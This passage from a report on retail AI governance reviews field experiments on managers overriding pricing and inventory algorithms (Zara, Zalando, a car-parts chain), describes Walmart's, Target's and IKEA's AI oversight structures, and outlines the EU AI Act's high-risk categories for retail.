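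The evidence for a difference between new and older parts is stronger than the evidence for an average loss. The researchers repeated their analysis with different samples and assumptions about stock. In most of these checks, the average loss was significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%. The gain on new parts and the losses on older ones were significant at the 5% level in nearly every check.

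The likely reason is private information, meaning facts missing from the algorithm's data. A new part has no sales record for the algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer, which buys parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore learn early which parts are selling, and they tell the chain's merchants. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk like this all the time. This explanation fits the pattern, but the trial did not test it directly.

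FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a parts-stocking model. Their discretion improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand, but they overrode the model only slightly more often for those parts than for parts with steady demand. The odds of an override were 5.71% higher, so a manager who overrides 50% of the recommendations for steady parts would override about 51% for volatile ones. A company that relies on managers to notice where a model performs poorly may find that they override it nearly as often where it performs well.

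### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants adjusted the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm instead of overriding its output. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that these adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

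In the earlier example, the merchant would replace the 15% chance of a sale with her own estimate of 50%, and the algorithm would calculate whether the part was worth keeping on the shelf. She could use what she has heard from the supplier, but she couldn't keep a part merely because she dislikes removing things. She would also commit to a number that someone could later compare with sales.

The gain probably did not come from new parts alone. Kesavan and colleagues list 17,476 parts handled by 24 merchants, and only 521, or 3%, were new parts in the growth stage. If parts earned similar profits, the new ones would have needed a gain of about 165% to produce the average gain by themselves. So the merchants seem to have had useful information about established parts too, although their overrides of such parts lost money in the first trial.

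The contrast between the two trials suggests that a firm should decide which part of a decision its staff can improve before it lets them override the algorithm. The trials don't establish that adjusting forecasts works better than overriding decisions, because they used different tools and no experiment has randomly assigned merchants to one method or the other.

People can also steer an algorithm by setting its targets. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) explains that Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, sets targets for revenue, profit and the average discount in each country. The algorithm then looks for the best discounts on about 900,000 articles across 25 countries. This is the first oversight task, setting the goal and limits, and it is separate from changing the price of a single article.

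### Why Zara's managers cut prices too soon

Until 2007, managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, set clearance prices through an informal manual process. Caro and Gallien (2011) worked with the company's pricing team to build one model for forecasting and another to choose prices. In a 2008 trial in all Belgian and Irish stores, the new process increased clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara then introduced it in other countries and expected managers to follow its recommendations, but they often did not.

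In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why managers override recommended prices, using records of seven clearance sales from winter 2010 to winter 2013. The data cover 20 groups of women's clothing, in 56 countries at the start and 84 by the end. One manager per country set the markdowns, usually weekly, with support from a small pricing committee. For each category of clothes sharing the same price, the system showed a recommended price and the revenue it was forecast to bring. The manager could enter another price and see how the forecast changed.

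In winter 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override it, and they followed 61.0% of its pricing recommendations. Franchise managers, who were free to ignore the system, followed 46.4%. When managers in either group departed from a recommendation, they usually chose a lower price. Often they cut the price in a week when the system had recommended no change.

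Before the system arrived, managers used a simple measure: how many weeks the stock would last at the current rate of sale. If it would outlast the clearance sale, they cut the price. Suppose a store has 100 coats priced at €60 and sells five a week, with ten weeks of the sale left. The stock would last 20 weeks, so the old rule calls for a cut. At €30, the store might sell nine a week, or 90 coats for €2,700. At €60, it would sell only 50, but for €3,000. Keeping the higher price would therefore earn €300 more, even though the 50 unsold coats would look like a failure and the store would still have to dispose of them.

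The managers' overrides followed the old rule. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the system for each extra week a category would take to sell out. Managers had also been used to merging price categories to have fewer prices to set. With each additional category, own-store managers were 2.6 points more likely to override, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, possibly because they left the harder problems to the system.

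Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, which the system maximised, so conflicting incentives don't explain this. Habit is a better explanation, and the system's screen may have reinforced it by keeping the old stock figures prominent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove which bias was at work. They also measured whether managers followed the recommendations, not what each override earned. The belief that most overrides were mistakes rests largely on the 2008 trial, and a manager who cut the price of coats during a warm winter may well have been right.

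### What raised adherence

Zara changed the screen twice. From summer 2011 it showed managers their revenue so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no significant effect. Managers had no way to tell whether a score of, say, 43 was good.

From summer 2012, the screen also showed the manager's own score for the same clothes in the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of managers who had followed the system least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that pattern may be chance, since people at an extreme in one period tend to be closer to the middle in the next.

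Zara introduced each change for everyone at once, so there was no control group. The researchers instead compared franchises with own-store countries. Managers in the own-store countries had asked for the changes and could also have responded to them. If they did, the true effect may have been larger than the comparison showed. Average adherence stayed below 70%. Revenue scores were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but other things had also changed over those three years.

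The own-store managers, who had helped improve the screen, followed the system more often from the start. Involving the business unit may have built trust, but these managers also had to use the system and worked together at headquarters in Spain, where they could see what their colleagues did. The data don't show which of these causes explains the difference.

In an experiment with sales experts, Krakowski (2025) found some support for fitting a tool to its users. Sales improved when the firm tailored how experts interacted with an AI system. Experts who used the system without tailoring performed worse than the control group, apparently because their roles were conflicting or unclear. The subjects were not store managers or merchants, so the result is only suggestive for retail.

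### Good and bad discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, an algorithm sets the price unless a person intervenes. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 discount levels from 0% to 70%, then chooses one. Category managers, who specialize in a particular kind of clothing, can set a larger discount but not a smaller one. In the period studied, their interventions covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

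A pricing manager in each country must approve the discounts, but does so in batches that can contain thousands of products and checks only whether the overall level of discount suits the country's targets. Each override at Zalando thus involves two people, as each confirmed match did at Foodstuffs, but at Zalando the second person doesn't judge the individual case.

The researchers ran two experiments in which Zalando randomly blocked some of the proposed discounts. The first lasted 15 days and covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. The category managers did not know about it, so they could not change their behaviour in response. To limit the commercial risk, the experiment included only the worse half of the managers' discounts, ranked by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price.

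Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase looks more dramatic than it is because it starts from a low base, as at least some of the products were losing money on average with the managers' discounts in place. Still, the overrides clearly reduced profit, even though they increased clothing sales.

The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products. This time Zalando blocked managers' discounts regardless of quality. Among products that would otherwise have received one, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit overall. Blocking the half of the discounts with the better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the other half seems to have increased it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

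Category managers follow fashion closely and can spot a trend before it shows up in sales. They also propose the same discount in every country, even where demand differs, because setting a separate price for each market would take too long. In interviews, some said they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it calculated its prices. Distrust is reasonable when managers have information the algorithm lacks, but they may also overrate their own judgement.

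The researchers propose using the forecast to block only the discounts likely to do harm. The test supports this for Zalando, but the method relies on the company's own forecasting tools to evaluate managers' decisions, and these are least reliable where a manager's private information is most valuable. At the car-parts chain, a similar filter might have blocked the profitable overrides on new parts. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando. Two weeks is short for fashion, since a coat that does not sell in March may need a deeper discount in April.

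### Workloads, bonuses and the department's interest

Some overrides correct a system's goal rather than its forecast. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied a supermarket chain whose software advised store managers on what to reorder. They analysed orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores. Managers consistently changed the advice by moving orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

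The software left out the cost of handling stock in the store. If it schedules 300 cases for Friday and 100 for Tuesday, staff can't unpack Friday's delivery while they serve the week's biggest crowd. A manager who moves 100 cases to Tuesday holds some stock for longer but avoids a backlog on Friday. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that managers improved on the system by considering this work and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping average stock similar. The evidence comes from statistical patterns at five stores, not a randomised trial, but it shows how overrides can help repair a system.

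Store managers elsewhere have changed the timing of orders with less apparent reason. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), an abstract for a research seminar, describes a field experiment in which managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended them and rushed to order when it did not. The researchers attributed this to behavioural biases. A head office that sees only altered order dates could not tell these managers from those avoiding a Friday pile-up.

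Incentives make the problem harder because an override can benefit a department while costing the company money. Suppose the head of meat, whose bonus depends on her department's profit, rejects a recommended price and discounts chicken more heavily. Her department earns £100 more, but some of the shoppers who buy the chicken would otherwise have bought salmon, and the fish counter earns £150 less. Her own figures improve, while the company loses £50. A manager whose bonus depends only on reducing waste might sell the chicken at £1 every evening, even when most shoppers would have paid £2.

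*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises a study of field data from a large retailer, in which managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. The data also suggest that overrides can do harm when misaligned incentives or pressure from stakeholders influence the decision. For instance, a buyer who has just negotiated a deal with a supplier has a reason to predict good sales for that supplier's products.

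A retailer can respond to these conflicts by changing what it pays department heads for, or by having someone outside the department review their overrides. At Tesco, store managers choose the price reductions, so the same conflicts can arise with no algorithmic recommendation to compare with their decisions.

### What an override log has to record

A basic override log contains the recommendation, the person's choice, the time and perhaps a reason. From it, a firm can learn that a store rejected 39% of its recommendations, but not whether 39% is too many. A store with few overrides may have a good model or staff who accept anything the model recommends. To find out which, the firm has to add outcomes to each entry, such as sales, profit, waste and complaints.

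Forecast overrides are the simplest to evaluate because both estimates can be compared with actual sales. If the system predicted 100 sales, the manager changed it to 80 and the store sold 85 without running out of stock, the manager was closer. Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning* and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when they were large. The data were not all from retail, but a retailer could make the same comparison with its own log.

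A price override is harder to score because the price affects sales, and the store can't observe what it would have sold at the price the worker rejected. Suppose the store worker in the earlier chicken example chooses £1.50 instead of the recommended £2. She sells 18 packs for £27, while the model had predicted £32, so she appears to have lost £5. But if rain kept shoppers at home, the store might have sold only 10 packs at £2, for £20, and her override would have brought in £7 more.

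The products she left alone are a poor comparison for her overrides, since she probably intervened where she expected trouble. A retailer needs similar cases in which someone proposed an override but it followed the algorithm's recommendation anyway. The car-parts chain and Zalando created such cases by ignoring some overrides at random. A grocer could do the same with a small share of its markdowns and record the results in a log like this one, which uses hypothetical figures.

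| Type of product | Overrides proposed | Average profit with the override | Average profit with the recommendation | Total effect if every override stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | £12 | £10 | +£200 |
| Established | 900 | £9 | £10 | −£900 |
| All | 1,000 | £9.30 | £10 | −£700 |

If the grocer looks only at the last row, it may forbid all overrides and save £700, but if it looks at the products separately, it can save £900 by stopping only the overrides that lose money. A single adherence target would push managers to give up the useful overrides too.

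This kind of experiment suits only decisions where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A retailer should never ignore an employee who removes food that may be unsafe, or tell staff to approach a shopper whose facial recognition match they have rejected. It can instead review a sample of those decisions afterwards, using evidence the employee did not have at the time.

Overrides also change the sales data that the algorithm uses to update its recommendations, according to a theoretical framework by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, summarised in CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026). As with the late markdown labels, the algorithm will learn from false data unless the records show the price that shoppers saw, which here was £1.50, not £2.

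A retailer usually needs information from several departments to keep a log of overrides. IT has the recommendations and the model version, store or pricing staff know why they made a change, and finance can calculate the profit. If IT alone keeps the log, it may treat every override as disobedience, while the pricing department has an interest in counting only the overrides that worked.

### Customers, fairness and joint teams

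These studies measure profit, revenue, stock, forecast accuracy or adherence. None was designed to measure whether a decision was fair or harmed a customer. If a store manager refuses to raise the price of bottled water before a forecast flood, a log that scores overrides by profit will show her decision as a mistake. Removing a slow-selling car part can raise a store's profit but leave the owner of an old car without a repair that day.

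In Zalando's experiments, the algorithm set different prices in different countries, while the category managers discounted a product equally everywhere. The researchers counted the equal discounts as a weakness because they didn't reflect differences in demand, but a customer might consider them fairer. Which approach looks better therefore depends on the measure chosen. Zalando doesn't set personal prices, so the fairness issue is milder there than at Instacart, but an experiment that measured only profit could not have settled it at either company.

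The same gap affects staff scheduling, which none of these studies cover. A manager who overrides a schedule changes someone's working hours, which can affect whether that employee can arrange childcare as well as how many people are at the tills. If the log recorded only sales per hour of labour, a manager who refused to call people in at short notice would appear to perform badly.

Tests of newer AI tools do not always examine human judgement. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, tried an inventory model for 30 days in September 2025, comparing the products the model managed with similar products outside the trial. *ORPR* (2025) reports that by October the model was managing 331 products and saving the company money. The trial tested the model, so it can't show whether planners would have improved or worsened the results by correcting its orders.

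All the experiments on overrides vary how much freedom individuals have. They compare a merchant's decision with an algorithm's, or block one manager's discount and let another stand. None compares departments overseen by a joint team of IT and business-unit heads with similar departments that lack one. Zara comes closest, because its pricing team helped design the system and some of its managers helped improve the screen, but it had no comparison group without their involvement. A joint team might use the findings to decide where staff may override the algorithm and what to record when they do, but the experiments did not test whether such a team would make better decisions than a pricing department working alone.

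## The structures that Walmart, Target and IKEA describe

The override experiments tested individual decisions, not the teams that oversee AI across a whole company. Most public information about those teams comes from the retailers themselves. Walmart has described its arrangements in more detail than Target or IKEA. Target created a senior AI post in August 2026, and an IKEA executive has explained how the company clears new uses of AI. These accounts show how the companies intend to divide the work, but they include no comparison of results with and without the structure. Companies can also fall well short of their written rules, as Rite Aid's unresolved alerts showed.

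### Walmart's board and management

Three board committees share oversight of AI at Walmart, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement*. The Audit Committee oversees the risks of AI tools, along with legal, privacy and cybersecurity risks. The Technology and eCommerce Committee gives guidance on how the company develops and uses AI. A third committee, which deals with pay and management development, reviews workforce matters.

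This arrangement partly separates the directors who guide the use of AI from those who oversee its risks. In April 2026, two of the Audit Committee's four members, including its chair, also sat on the technology committee. These two hear about new projects early, but may later have to judge the risks of plans they helped shape.

Sarah Friar, who chaired the technology committee, is the chief financial officer of OpenAI. Walmart lets customers shop through OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Anadolu Agency's *How leading retailers worldwide are putting AI to work*. Walmart's board reviewed its directors' business ties and found that Friar's did not affect her independence. For ties like hers, the sums were below $1 million or below 5% of the other company's revenue. The 5% limit is generous for a large supplier, since it comes to $500 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Friar is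 not on the Audit Committee, which oversees AI risk.

The Audit Committee met nine times in the year to January 2026, which is too seldom to catch a bad markdown. Walmart gives "business operations" primary responsibility for managing risks, with support from its compliance and internal audit departments. This resembles the three lines of defence described earlier. If a pricing model went wrong, the department that uses it would apparently be accountable for the result, even if IT had to repair the model.

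Walmart's *Digital Trust*, a page on the company's website, adds that "cross-functional management teams" and the chief information security officer support the Audit Committee. Dedicated teams oversee responsible AI, data governance and privacy. The security officer periodically meets the committee in private and can raise concerns there without other executives present. Walmart mentions no such meeting for whoever leads responsible AI.

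### From Digital Citizenship to Digital Trust

Walmart's best-documented governance team is Digital Citizenship. The table traces its development from *Digital citizenship* (2021) through *Digital Citizenship* (2023) and *Responsible Use of Data and Technology* (2024) to the current Digital Trust page.

| Date | Staff described | Main rules relevant to AI | AI named in the Audit Committee's remit |
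|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Business, compliance and legal | Principles for biometric tools | No |
| March 2023 | Business, compliance and legal | Policy on AI and automated decisions | No |
| May 2024 | Compliance and legal | AI policies and a public pledge | No |
| 2026 | "Dedicated teams", members not described | Digital Trust Principles, approved tools and reviews | Yes |

Walmart's early team was broader than an IT or legal department. In 2023 it worked with human resources, operations, marketing and technology. Walmart also appointed data owners and stewards inside business units, who were accountable for how their departments used data, a narrower duty than accountability for a model's decisions. The 2024 description leaves out business staff. Walmart may have changed the team or only the wording, but a team of lawyers and compliance staff would need others to tell it how a system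 affects a store.

The team's formal power is also uncertain. Walmart's *Nuala O'Connor*, a company biography of the lawyer who led the team, describes its job as "providing advice across the company". Departments can ignore advice unless a policy requires them to follow it. The biometric principles did allow for "non-use" of a technology in some markets, so Walmart had at least considered when it should not use a tool.

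Walmart's *Our Responsible AI Pledge* (October 2023) makes public promises under six headings: transparency, security, privacy, fairness, accountability and customer-centricity. Under fairness, Walmart commits to regularly evaluating AI tools for bias. Under accountability, it promises AI "managed by people". It also promises to continually review whether its tools are accurate and useful. Without a timetable or published results, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping these promises.

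The newer Digital Trust Principles mostly describe what Walmart will "seek to" do, whereas the pledge often used "commit". The page doesn't mention the pledge, the Digital Citizenship team or the word "bias". These omissions don't prove that Walmart has dropped any of them, and Walmart (2025) called the team "critical" as recently as June 2025. Unlike the pledge, the principles make a useful distinction by saying that oversight should be proportionate to risk and that people should apply judgement "where it matters most", though somebody still has to decide which systems meet that description.

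### How a new use is reviewed at Walmart

A reader has to piece together the route from proposal to launch from documents published between 2023 and 2026, and some steps may have changed in that time. Suppose store operations wants software to rank applicants for shop jobs. Walmart keeps a list of approved internal AI tools, so an unlisted product would presumably need approval first. The software would need a privacy assessment because it uses personal data, and compliance staff would also review it. It would probably also count as a "higher-impact" system, which Walmart evaluates for risks to individuals, although the Digital Trust page doesn't define the term.

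O'Connor described the next checks in SiliconANGLE's *Walmart goes all-in on generative AI* (2023). When a system made decisions about people, her team worked with the engineers to make sure they had tried to prevent bias. Walmart screened any application that affected people, first during development and again before launch.

An AI governance steering committee, which O'Connor co-chaired, approved promising projects. Executives met regularly to show what their groups were doing, and subgroups dealt with subjects such as data governance and ethical information management. This is the closest thing to a joint team that Walmart describes. But the committee was meant to champion promising uses, so any resistance had to come mainly from the separate screening. Neither O'Connor nor the other executive interviewed gave an example of a project that Walmart had rejected.

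Walmart continuously tested customer-facing AI for drift after launch. For systems affecting people, O'Connor said, "now we're building an ongoing monitoring process as well". Walmart had therefore not yet finished the post-launch checks for systems that could lead to someone losing their job.

Suppose the applicant software recommends 50% of men and 49% of women in tests before launch. A year later, after Walmart has changed the jobs it advertises, the figures are 50% and 35%. The difference might reflect a change in who applies, or the model might be misjudging women. The tests before launch can't show which explanation is right, because the gap did not exist then. Somebody has to look at the new figures, investigate and have the authority to suspend the rankings.

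Walmart's current principles include "monitoring performance over time", but the company does not publish who receives the results or what would make them stop a system. Its cybersecurity arrangements were far more specific in 2023. It tested its incident response twice a year, required staff to report violations and sent severe incidents to top management. Employees had a procedure to follow if they discovered a data breach, but anyone who noticed the gap in recommendations might first have had to find the right person to tell. Rite Aid's settlement had the same imbalance between cybersecurity and AI oversight.

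Monitoring is harder still when outside suppliers run the systems. In the 2023 account of its digital citizenship and cybersecurity programmes, Walmart acknowledged that it had less visibility and control over external systems than over its own. If another company hosted the applicant software, Walmart might need that company's data just to calculate the two percentages.

### AI agents and new executives

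In July 2025, Walmart announced plans to combine dozens of AI tools into four "super agents" (Fortune, 2025). An AI agent is software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, instead of giving a single recommendation. Suresh Kumar, Walmart's technology chief, said in Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that more specialised agents, including one for human resources, would operate inside the super agents.

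Combining tools can make it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a manager asks an agent to fill a Saturday shift. The agent takes a sales forecast from one system and staff availability from another, then assigns an employee who had asked for the day off. The forecast may have been right and the request properly recorded, but the agent may have made a mistake when it combined them. Store operations, human resources and IT could each show that its own part worked. Before launch, the company would need to name a person accountable for the whole task, as well as those accountable for each component.

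Walmart also created two new executive posts. It hired Daniel Danker from Instacart as executive vice president for AI acceleration, product and design, reporting directly to the chief executive, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart Snags Top Instacart Exec to Lead AI Efforts* (2025). The second executive, in charge of AI platforms, would report to Kumar, according to CIO Dive. In May 2024, when Walmart last described Digital Citizenship's reporting line, the team's head reported to the chief legal officer. This kept the team independent of the engineers but put its head one level further from the chief executive than Danker.

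In early 2026 Walmart's new chief executive, John Furner, began centralising platforms so that the company's operating segments could concentrate on customers. Modern Retail's *What C-Suite additions and new board members at Walmart, Target signal* (2026) quotes him saying this would speed up shared capabilities. A central team can fix a fault for every store at once. But Walmart's proxy statement gives business operations primary responsibility for managing risks. These departments may now rely on systems they can't change or switch off themselves, so they need an agreed way to make the central team act.

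In May, Kumar and Danker told staff in a memo that they had reorganised the technology teams to "make ownership clearer", according to Reuters' *Walmart cuts 1,000 roles to simplify operations, source says* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Walmart would cut or relocate about 1,000 corporate employees, and that a person with knowledge of the matter denied a connection with AI. Clearer ownership could solve the problem of the Saturday shift if it extends to faults after launch, but the published parts of the memo concern how Walmart organises its work in general.

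### What some shareholders wanted to know

In June 2026 Walmart's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on how the company addresses and measures AI's effects on its workforce. United for Respect Education Fund, an advocacy group, argues for the proposal in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2026). It says Walmart discloses committees but not the measures they use. The disclosures it wants include controls and audits for bias in hiring, scheduling and pay, and comparisons of injuries and staff turnover between more and less automated sites.

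Such figures would be a first step towards evidence of automation's effects, though they would need careful reading because a highly automated warehouse may also be newer or handle lighter goods. But a committee can't know whether automation has made the work safer without seeing them.

The board opposed the proposal, saying that Walmart already discloses enough through its annual filings, investor events and other reports. It said a separate report could be speculative or quickly outdated, and that directors had discussed AI several times in the past year. The proposal received about 4.95% of the votes, according to Walmart (2026). The founding Walton family, which has two members on the board, owns a large share of the company. The vote does not measure how well the committees do their work.

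The Fund's own evidence is also limited. It surveyed Walmart employees between November 2025 and April 2026 and found that nearly 70% of respondents did not trust the company to prioritise their well-being when introducing AI. It doesn't give the sample size or explain how it recruited respondents, so the figure can't be generalised to Walmart's workforce of 2.1 million. Still, employees who distrust a system may be less willing to report its mistakes through company channels.

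### Target's chief AI officer

Target, an American general merchandise chain, instead created a single senior post. Chandhu Nair, who had overseen stores, data, AI and innovation at the home improvement chain Lowe's, became its first chief AI officer on 24 August, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Target appoints its first chief AI officer* (2026). Nair reports to Prat Vemana, Target's chief information and product officer, according to Customer Experience Dive.

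Target says Nair will bring "greater focus and coordination to AI across the enterprise", according to HRD's *Target names first chief AI officer*. Anadolu Agency reports that his responsibilities include customer experiences, employee tools, inventory and business decisions. In Retail TouchPoints' *Target Taps Its First Chief AI Officer as Tech Push Deepens* (2026), he said his first priority would be to listen, learn and focus AI where it could make a measurable difference.

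PVH, the American fashion group that owns Calvin Klein, and B&M, a British discount chain, also created dedicated AI posts that summer, according to mind Retail's *Which 3 retailers structured their AI governance this summer?* (2026).

Target needs to coordinate across time zones. In Business Standard's *Target bets on AI to drive enterprise strategy and retail operations*, Vemana said that AI supports decisions about what to buy, how much, when and for which stores. Staff in Bengaluru do much of this work, but the merchants are in Minneapolis, more than ten hours behind. A merchant who doubts a recommendation at noon may have to wait until the next day for an explanation. A chief AI officer could ensure that each system has a named contact in both cities and someone who can suspend it overnight.

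### Whether the same person should promote AI and check it

Target's published description of Nair's role is mainly about adoption. His coordination work could include checking systems after launch, but the description doesn't make clear whether he can stop a system or whether a separate team can overrule him. Target's legal, risk or audit staff may hold that power.

There are good reasons to give one person both jobs. A chief AI officer who knows every system can notice when two departments have the same fault, and has engineers who can repair it. It is also fair for the person who gets credit for a successful launch to answer for a failure. A separate reviewer may hear about projects late, understand them poorly and become someone departments try to avoid. Having one owner also fits the practice of naming a single accountable person, marked "A", on a responsibility chart.

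The argument against this arrangement is that an executive who has promised faster adoption has a reason to see an early warning as a minor fault, and may sincerely believe it is one. NIST's advice to keep testers separate from developers addresses this problem. Tesco's AI strategy group faces the same conflict. At Target, anyone who disagreed with Nair would first appeal to Vemana, whose job is to deliver technology and products.

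Target uses several AI agents to vet suppliers in three hours, a process that used to take a month, according to Business Standard. The agents check a supplier's background, finances, credibility and compliance with Target's standards. Suppose the old process rejected 50 of every 1,000 suppliers and the new one rejects 30. The 20 additional suppliers approved could be sound businesses that slow paperwork used to exclude, or bad ones that the agents missed. The time saved would be the same either way. An independent reviewer could investigate by vetting a sample of approved and rejected suppliers by hand, without seeing the agents' answers.

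The executive in charge of AI should still monitor the system every day, because waiting for an outside reviewer would be slow. But if a system can wrongly deny somebody work, accuse a shopper or admit an unsafe supplier, someone who does not gain from the launch should be able to order a review and suspend the system. One executive can probably do both jobs for a tool that suggests wording for product pages, where an editor can quickly correct a mistake.

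### IKEA's governance team

IKEA operates through franchises, so a policy at one IKEA company doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Inter IKEA Group owns the concept and develops the product range. Ingka Group, the largest franchisee, runs most of the stores. The description of the governance team comes from Francesco Marzoni, whom CIO Dive identifies as chief data and analytics officer of "Ikea Retail", Ingka's name for its store business. His account therefore probably describes Ingka's team. It may not cover the franchisor or stores run by other companies, such as Al-Futtaim, an Emirati group that mind Retail lists as managing the IKEA brand.

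The company adopted a digital ethics policy in 2019. In 2021 it added a responsible AI policy and a team to set rules for carrying it out. The team consists of technologists, lawyers, policy specialists and people with a design background. Marzoni says the team defines "how we play and which processes we need to have in place".

Designers are an unusual but sensible addition. At Zara, what the pricing system displayed on screen affected whether managers followed it. A designer could make the reason for an AI recommendation easier to read, or put the button for rejecting it where a busy employee will find it. A lawyer might confirm that the button exists without noticing that it is hard to find.

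Marzoni chose not to write a separate AI strategy because he wanted projects to start from the company's business priorities, such as shorter delivery times or cheaper loading of shipments. The business therefore decides what a system is for, while the governance team sets the conditions it must meet. For example, a logistics manager would decide that faster loading is worth pursuing, then have to show that the proposed tool meets the rules.

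The people who submit a new use must provide proof of compliance before it can go ahead. The company also reviews whether uses fall into the "prohibited" or "high-risk" categories of the EU's AI Act, which the next section explains. Software that arranges boxes in a lorry would normally raise fewer concerns than software that ranks job applicants. Marzoni says the process was reactive at first but now takes place before implementation.

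Requiring proof in advance gives the company a clear ground for refusing clearance when evidence is missing. The applicant has to gather the evidence, so a small governance team doesn't need to search the whole company for risky projects. But the applicant also chooses what evidence to present and wants approval. This process can fail, as when Rite Aid's vendor questionnaires covered data security but not accuracy. The team needs enough technical skill to ask for tests that an applicant did not volunteer.

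Marzoni doesn't explain whether the team could refuse a use that is lawful but that it thinks unwise, or whether the executive who wants it could appeal. Personalised offers, for instance, might comply with every rule but give two neighbours very different prices. He describes alignment with the EU requirements as "super easy and quick", which may mean that the company had prepared well or that few of its uses were difficult.

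His account of oversight ends at clearance. He lists human oversight as a company priority, but specifically oversight "in development". Around 30,000 employees already have access to an AI assistant, and an approval process can't detect a later change in customer behaviour or a supplier's update to its model. If the store operator relies on business owners to report later problems, they should be required to provide evidence after launch, just as they are before it.

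### The retail federation's principles and PACT AI

The NRF principles from November 2023 call for governance teams drawn from across the business, and the companies can be compared against that standard. IKEA's team includes several professions, but the four that Marzoni names do not include store operations, pricing or human resources. Walmart's early team came closer because it included business staff and had links to several departments. Target's new executive does not meet the standard by himself, although he could lead or join such a team.

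The NRF also recommends that retailers keep track of which AI tools they use, for what purpose and with what data. Walmart's list of approved tools could supply part of this record. But the same chatbot might write product descriptions in one department and summarise injury complaints in another, so the record also has to state each use. The NRF's principles call for additional controls, including human oversight, on AI that monitors people in stores for security. The NRF published this advice a month before the FTC announced its case against Rite Aid.

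The NRF recommends continuing review of systems that monitor or assess employees' performance. Its stated aim is to ensure compliance with existing law, which leaves out some of what worries the Walmart employees in the Fund's survey, since a schedule can be legal and still make childcare impossible. The NRF calls its principles a "high-level reference framework – not a checklist", so a retailer can support them without having to pass a test.

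In 2026 the NRF became a founding member of the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI (PACT AI). The group brings together businesses, technical experts, AI insurers and civil society organisations, according to Retail Insight Network. It works on AI assurance, which means checking whether a system operates as intended and identifying the risks of using it. Its three areas of work are policy and advocacy, professional standards for assessors, and a market for their services.

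Outside assessors could supply some of the evidence missing from company descriptions. They could compare Walmart's applicant recommendations before and after launch, vet a sample of Target's suppliers again, or test whether an IKEA employee can find the override button. Insurers that would have to pay for a system's mistakes also have a financial reason to want accurate tests. But PACT AI's members and potential customers include retailers, so the value of these assessments depends heavily on whether assessors can publish unwelcome results.

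Testing whether software works "as intended" also doesn't assess the retailer's intention itself. Instacart's price tests may have measured shoppers' responses as designed, but to judge whether the tests were fair, an assessor would have needed a limit the retailer had set in advance, such as the largest price difference allowed between two shoppers' baskets.

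## What the EU AI Act asks of a retailer that uses AI

Walmart, Target and IKEA largely decided for themselves how to oversee their AI systems. In the EU, the AI Act will make some of that oversight compulsory. The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text. Tesco is British, but the Act covers it because it has stores in Ireland and central Europe.

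The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and requires firms to disclose some others, such as chatbots. Most AI falls into none of these groups, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains.

### Which retail systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It can also qualify under Annex I as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The retail systems most likely to be high-risk come under Annex III.

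| Retail system | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Scheduling that ranks staff by behaviour | High-risk | It allocates work by evaluating people |
| Monitoring and rating staff performance | High-risk | Annex III lists worker management |
| Credit scoring for a store card | High-risk | Annex III lists creditworthiness, but exempts fraud detection |
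| Facial recognition against a watchlist | High-risk, if lawful at all | Annex III lists remote biometric identification |
| Reading shoppers' emotions | High-risk, if lawful at all | Annex III lists emotion recognition, which the Act mostly bans for staff |
| Prices, stock forecasts, product recommendations | Generally not high-risk | Annex III does not list them |

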